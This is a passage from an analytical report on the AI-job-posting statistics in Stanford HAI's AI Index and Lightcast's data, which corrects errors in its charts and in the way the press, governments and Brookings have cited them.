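California had about 4 million postings of all kinds (170,881 ÷ 0.0426), and the District of Columbia had about 220,000. The District therefore contributes little to the national total, even though a larger share of its postings mention AI than in any state. Texas has the second-highest number of AI postings, but its share is below the national average. Massachusetts, Florida and Washington have almost the same number of AI postings, but a posting in Washington is two and a half times as likely to mention AI as one in Florida.

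The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between the last two editions, Washington's share of US AI postings fell from 4.72% to 3.93%, while the AI share of its own postings rose from 3.27% to 4.03%. AI postings became more common in Washington, but their number grew faster in the rest of the country.

The AI Index itself has confused the measures. Kariuki describes a chart as showing four states' share of "total AI-related job postings", but it shows the AI share of those states' postings. Stanford HAI made the same mistake in the 2024 edition. The chart titles, "Percentage of US AI job postings by state" and "Percentage of US states' job postings in AI", are easy to confuse.

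Stanford HAI also misprints California's share of US AI postings, giving it as 17.2% and then as 17.9% in the same paragraph. The first figure is right, since California had 170,881 of the 994,372 AI postings on the map, or 17.18%. The 17.9% appears in a sentence about a long decline from over 25% in 2012. That decline is real but seems to have reversed lately, since the share was 15.31% for 2023 in the 2024 edition and 15.70% for 2024 in the 2025 edition.

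Lightcast's "Four Takeaways" lists 4.46% for the District of Columbia, but the AI Index lists 6.18%. Lightcast's other page on the 2026 edition has the correct figure.

Rankings of small states need particular caution. Vermont rose from 31st to eighth by AI share in one year (counting the District of Columbia as a state), as its AI postings went from 1,304 to 4,452. Its total postings, calculated from the published number and share of AI postings, rose by about half, from 91,000 to 139,000. The totals for Wyoming and West Virginia rose even more, while California's rose by only 4%. Vermont's employers probably did not advertise half as many jobs again. Lightcast may have added sources or changed how it assigns postings to states, or companies may have advertised more remote jobs separately in each state.

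### Skill clusters and the most common skills

The cluster figures are percentages of all US postings. They overlap because one posting can list both machine learning and generative AI, so the ten figures for 2025 add up to 4.11%, more than the overall AI posting share of 2.56%. Dividing a cluster's figure by 2.56% gives its share of AI postings, which is about 66% for the general "artificial intelligence" cluster, 39% for machine learning and 16% for generative AI.

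The 2025 edition gives generative AI's figure as 0.22% for 2024, and the 2026 edition gives it as 0.41% for 2025. The two figures aren't quite comparable because Lightcast moved ChatGPT to the AI agents cluster after the 2025 edition.

The AI Index also counts the other skills that appear in AI postings. A skill's count can rise while its share of those postings falls. Lightcast highlights the programming language Python, which appeared in 258,674 AI postings in 2025, up nearly 30% from the year before. But the total number of AI postings grew by about 51%, from roughly 658,000 in the 2025 edition to 994,000 in the 2026 edition, so Python's share fell from 30% to 26%. This fits the idea that AI terms are spreading to jobs that don't involve programming.

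### The error in the generative AI chart

The number of postings that name "generative artificial intelligence" has grown quickly. Stanford HAI reported 15,410 for 2023 in the 2024 edition, and Kariuki reported 66,635 for 2024. In the newest edition, Stanford HAI revised the 2024 figure slightly to 65,557 and reported 138,188 for 2025, an increase of 111%.

Yet Stanford HAI also writes that the share of AI postings with generative AI skills fell by 5%. The chart behind this claim shows the skill "generative artificial intelligence" falling from 66.08% to 62.62%, on an axis labeled as a share of AI postings. These figures can't be shares of AI postings, because only about 16% of AI postings mention any generative AI skill.

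The 2024 edition makes it possible to work out what the percentages are. It lists counts for six generative AI skills in 2023:

- 15,410 + 4,669 + 2,841 + 1,299 + 1,102 + 372 = 25,693 mentions
- 15,410 ÷ 25,693 = 59.98%

The chart in that edition shows exactly 59.98%, so the base is the total number of times postings mention a generative AI skill. A posting that names both "generative artificial intelligence" and "large language modeling" counts twice. The newest edition is consistent with this. Its ten listed skills have 218,599 mentions in 2025, and 138,188 is 63.2% of that. The printed 62.62% implies about 2,000 more mentions, presumably of skills too rare to make the top ten.

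In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI described the percentages as shares of "all generative AI job postings". This was nearly right, but the axis label was already wrong. Kariuki repeated the label's error, and the newest edition presents it as a finding.

The true share of AI postings comes from dividing each count by the total number of AI postings in the same edition:

- 2023: 15,410 ÷ 461,000 ≈ 3%
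- 2024: 66,635 ÷ 658,000 ≈ 10%
- 2025: 138,188 ÷ 994,000 ≈ 14%

So the share rose by more than a third in 2025. The 5% fall only means that other generative AI terms grew faster. For instance, mentions of "prompt engineering" rose by 261%, and those of "retrieval augmented generation", in which a model looks up documents before it answers, rose by 337%.

### ChatGPT and AI agents

The same error affects a claim about chatbots. Lightcast writes that ChatGPT, conversational AI and chatbot "all saw a decrease" from 2024 to 2025. Hatton and Lowney, in *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, repeat this for ChatGPT and chatbot, describing it as a decrease in the number of postings.

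Stanford HAI's two charts of AI agent skills list the skills in different orders, so matching counts to shares takes some care. The share chart shows ChatGPT falling from 25.26% to 16.43%. The only printed pair of counts that matches is 5,535 postings in 2024 and 14,376 in 2025. Dividing these counts by ChatGPT's shares gives totals of about 21,900 mentions in 2024 and 87,500 in 2025, the same totals that the other skills' figures give.

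| Skill | Postings, 2024 | Postings, 2025 | Share of AI agent skill mentions | Share of AI postings (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5,535 | 14,376 | 25.26% → 16.43% | 0.8% → 1.4% |
| Conversational AI | 5,430 | 6,976 | 24.78% → 7.97% | 0.8% → 0.7% |
| Chatbot | 2,316 | 4,596 | 10.57% → 5.25% | 0.4% → 0.5% |

The number of postings rose for all three terms, and by 160% for ChatGPT. Only conversational AI fell as a share of AI postings, and only slightly. But all three grew more slowly than newer terms in the same cluster, such as "agentic AI", which went from 151 postings to 16,541.

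Lightcast may have counted skill mentions as postings in its total for AI agents, in which case the real number of postings is lower. Hatton and Lowney report over 86,000 postings with agentic AI skills in 2025, almost the same as the 87,500 mentions of those skills. The two figures could be this close only if very few postings named more than one of the skills, but "agentic AI" and "AI agents" seem likely to appear together. The generative AI cluster, by comparison, has about 1.4 mentions per posting.

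Hatton and Lowney's breakdown of these postings suggests that most are for people who build agents. Engineers and software developers dominate. The median advertised salary is $153,000, compared with $141,000 for AI postings in general. Large companies are overrepresented, with the Fortune 1000 placing about 30% of agent postings but only 12% of all postings. A few big employers could therefore change this figure considerably from one year to the next.

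## How journalists and policymakers cite the figures

The AI posting shares quoted in newspapers and on government websites have usually come through Stanford HAI's charts, and sometimes also through Lightcast's marketing or Our World in Data. The number tends to be copied correctly, but often without its definition or Lightcast's name.

### From the database to the press

Lightcast counted about 995,000 AI postings out of 39 million in the United States in 2025. Stanford HAI's country chart shows only the ratio, 2.56%, and credits Lightcast, with a footnote on revised counts. Without the totals, readers can't see that Singapore's 4.69% is a percentage of a much smaller market. Stanford HAI's text also describes postings that "required AI skills", although a posting counts if it mentions just one AI skill.

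Many readers probably read only the highlights at the front of the chapter. None of the ten highlights in the 2026 edition gives an AI posting share, although the US figure rose by more than half in 2025. The 2024 edition's highlights did include a much smaller fall in 2023. Those highlights also appear in that edition's web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2024 AI Index Report* (2024).

Lightcast gives the posting figures more prominence in its promotion. It puts the US share at 2.5% in its "Four Takeaways" and at 2.6% on its main page about the edition. The figure is 2.56%, which Lightcast truncated in the first case and rounded in the second. The "Four Takeaways" also include growth rates, such as 55% for 2025. Neither page repeats the footnote on revisions.

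Lightcast also writes that when new AI skills appear in job postings, organizations "have moved beyond experimentation" and are making strategic investments. An advertisement for a copywriter who knows ChatGPT is weak evidence of that. Lightcast also has a commercial interest in the claim, since the same page offers customers research made with the models it used for Stanford.

Lightcast's *Quantifying AI* (2025), a newsletter on the previous edition, gives journalists better advice, which is not to judge the trend from 2022 and 2023 alone. But it then calls the longer trend a "steady climb", although the US share fell in 2020 as well as in 2023.

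Our World in Data gives more context than most sources that cite the figures. Its notes give the one-skill rule and explain that the skill list changes every year and that the data leave out jobs not advertised online. In September 2025, the notes included the one-skill rule but not the other two points. The suggested credit, "Lightcast via AI Index Report (2026)", names the supplier, the publication and the edition.

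The notes still don't warn that figures for past years change between editions. After the next update, due in April 2027, the same web address may show different figures for those years. A link to a dated archive copy avoids this problem.

### California's 15.7%

In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), includes a passage headed "California's AI dominance". Citing the 2025 AI Index, it states that "In 2024, 15.7% of all U.S. AI job postings were in California", ahead of Texas with 8.8% and New York with 5.8%.

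This citation is sound because it gives the right place, year, edition and denominator, and doesn't confuse California's share of US AI postings with the AI share of California's own postings. Size explains only part of California's lead, since the state had about 10% of all US postings in 2025 but 17% of the AI postings.

The release's main omission is a definition of "AI job postings." The sentence comes shortly after a claim that 32 of the 50 top AI companies are in California, so a reader could easily think the term means jobs at such companies. It also includes postings by other employers, such as a hospital's advertisement for an analyst who knows machine learning. The release doesn't name Lightcast either.

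News coverage left out more of the figure's context. Diya TV's *California becomes the first state to pass a frontier AI safety law* states that "Last year, 15.7% of all U.S. AI job postings came from California", without giving a source. The statement was correct when it was published, but someone who reads the article in 2026 may take "last year" to mean 2025, when the figure was 17.18%.

The job figure had no visible influence on SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. The governor's office traces the law to an expert report on AI safeguards and cites the 15.7% figure to promote the state.

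There is little evidence that AI posting shares have influenced any government's decisions. The introduction to the 2025 AI Index says the report has been cited in *The New York Times*, Bloomberg and *The Guardian* and used by policymakers and government agencies around the world. But this refers to the report as a whole, and the posting figures take up only a few of its more than 450 pages.

### National rankings

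The United Arab Emirates used its figure in a similar way. In April 2026, Khaleej Times ran *UAE ranks among leading global AI hubs in AI Index 2026* (2026), a story from the state news agency WAM. The story places the UAE "among global leaders in demand for AI workforce" and correctly gives the AI share of the country's job listings as 2.87%.

The country ranked seventh of 22, above the United States, so the description is generous but defensible. But WAM leaves out that it had ranked fifth of 21 a year earlier. WAM also writes that the AI Index "highlighted" the 2.87% figure, which is only a label at the end of a line in Stanford HAI's country chart.

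Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore surpasses traditional economic powerhouses in AI adoption* is more careful about the source, naming Lightcast and limiting the ranking to the countries Lightcast tracks. But it says that high adoption of AI in Singapore "is fueling demand for AI talent", which the posting data can't show.

Adoption figures elsewhere in Stanford HAI's chapter give some reason to doubt that adoption explains Singapore's AI posting share. In late 2025, 44% of people in France used AI, compared with 28% in the United States, yet the AI posting share was 0.99% in France and 2.56% in the United States. A high rate of use therefore doesn't guarantee a high posting share, though adoption may still matter in Singapore.

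For Singapore, the *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, puts the AI share of job postings at 5.3% in 2025, based on about 1.6 million postings. The AI Index puts it at 4.69% for the same year. Both figures could be right, but the difference between them doesn't show growth.

In Europe, the website AI World combined Lightcast data with the AI Index to compare the EU with the United States. It reports that California alone had as many AI postings in 2025 as Germany, France and Italy together. It also reports that AI's share of job postings is still around 1% in many EU countries, against 2.5% in the United States. This is one of the better citations because AI World lists the exact charts it used and concedes that critics might call job postings a far-fetched proxy for AI development. Some of the gap may reflect Lightcast's new skills model for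 German, French and Italian.

### Studies that use Lightcast's data directly

Some widely quoted Lightcast figures don't come from the AI Index. *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, used Lightcast's data directly. Brookings' *Five charts that reveal the geography of the AI economy* instead took its data from the 2021 edition of the Index and put AI postings at less than 1% of the US total.

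CBS News brought the second study to a large audience in *Job listings looking for people with AI skills are rising fast*. It reported that AI postings grew by nearly 29% a year on average over 15 years, compared with 11% for postings overall, and by over 100% in the latest year. Site Selection's *AI & the Workforce* gives a more precise rate of 28.5% for 2010 to 2025 and reports that AI postings made up 2.5% of all openings.

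These growth rates refer to the number of AI postings, while the AI Index's US trend is a percentage of all postings. The two rates reported by CBS News allow a rough conversion:

- AI postings: 1.285 to the power of 15 ≈ 43 times as many
- All postings: 1.11 to the power of 15 ≈ 4.8 times as many
- AI share: 43 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 9 times as high, or about 16% growth a year

So the share grew by about 16% a year, not 29%. Employers probably didn't have nearly five times as many jobs to fill in 2025 as in 2010, so some of the growth in all postings must come from employers moving their advertisements online or from Lightcast adding sources. This also inflates the count of AI postings, but it affects their share less.

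Brookings' figures also can't be mixed with the AI Index's. CBS News, citing Brookings, reports that Silicon Valley accounts for 13% of US AI postings and Seattle for 7%. In the AI Index's 2025 edition, the whole state of Washington had 4.72%. California had 15.7%, which would leave less than 3% for Los Angeles, San Diego and the rest of the state outside the Bay Area. Brookings must have used a different period, skill list or way of assigning postings to places.

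The 2.5% figure is easy to misread for the same reason. Brookings and Lightcast each published a 2.5% that looks like the same statistic, but the two come from separate calculations. Brookings published its figure in July 2025, when the newest AI Index figure was 1.79%, for 2024. Lightcast's figure, published the following spring, is truncated from 2.56% and covers the whole of 2025.

The CBS News article reports 3,780 postings mentioning generative AI skills in 2010, which looks wrong because the term became common in job advertisements only much later. The year may be a misprint, or the count may include older skills such as text-to-speech, which the AI Index also lists under generative AI.

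Using the data directly seems closer to policy work than citing the AI Index. Brookings sorted 195 metropolitan areas into six groups by 14 measures of AI readiness and recommended priorities for each group, such as basic AI literacy where activity is low. Galeano and colleagues at the Atlanta Fed wrote for people who run workforce training programs and broke demand down by the education employers ask for. National and state averages don't help much with such questions. But both publications offer recommendations or background research rather than policy decisions.

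### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford HAI also ranks countries by their overall AI activity, using its Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Lightcast's data had no effect on the default ranking in the 2024 version. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) includes the AI posting share among the tool's 42 indicators but gives it a weight of zero, because the data covered only 14 of the tool's 36 countries (39%) in 2023, the same number as in the 2024 edition's chart.

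Users can change the weights, on a scale from 0 to 10. The tool rescales each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest 100. It then takes a weighted average within each of eight categories, such as education or the economy, and another across the categories. The weights of the other economic indicators add up to 63, and the economy makes up 22.86% of the final score. Suppose a user gives job postings a weight of 6, the same as LinkedIn's measure of AI hiring:

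- Share of the economy category: 6 ÷ (63 + 6) ≈ 8.7%
- Share of the final score: 8.7% × 22.86% ≈ 2%

Even this small effect would be partly artificial. The tool fills gaps with the median of the countries that have data, so the other 22 countries would all get the same score for job postings. These 22 would include China and probably Singapore, which first appeared in the AI Index's chart a year later.

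*Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), Stanford HAI's announcement of the tool, credits the United States with "the highest number of AI job postings" in 2023, but the indicator is a percentage and can't show which country had the most postings. The claim is probably true of the countries Lightcast covered, which didn't include China.

The weights may have changed since then. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a "streamlined" set of indicators, and Stanford HAI plans another update by the end of 2026.

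### Correcting a loose sentence

A website's article on the 2025 edition, AltIndex's *Singapore Becomes Global Leader in AI Jobs, Nearly Doubling U.S. Share* (2025), contains this claim about 2024:

> "the largest share of AI-related job postings worldwide was located in Singapore"

This literally means that more of the world's AI postings were in Singapore than in any other country, but Lightcast reports that the United States had the most. If Singapore had 1.6 million postings in 2025, as in PwC's data, 4.69% of them would be about 75,000, compared with 995,000 AI postings in the United States.

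AltIndex's next sentence correctly gives AI postings as a share of all job postings in the country, nearly 3.3%. The headline's comparison is also fair, because 3.27% is 1.8 times the US figure of 1.79%. But "becomes" suggests that Singapore had just overtaken the United States, when in fact it had just been added to the chart. "Worldwide" is also too broad, because the chart covered only 21 countries and territories.

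A corrected version would be:

> In 2024, 3.27% of online job postings in Singapore mentioned at least one AI skill on Lightcast's list, the highest percentage among the 21 countries and territories in Stanford's 2025 AI Index.

A headline writer could shorten this to "Singapore has highest share of job ads mentioning AI among 21 economies", as long as the article gives the rest.

A writer updating the sentence has to change four details together: the percentage to 4.69%, the year to 2025, the number of places to 22 and the edition to the 2026 AI Index. Adding "up from 3.27%" would mix figures from two editions.
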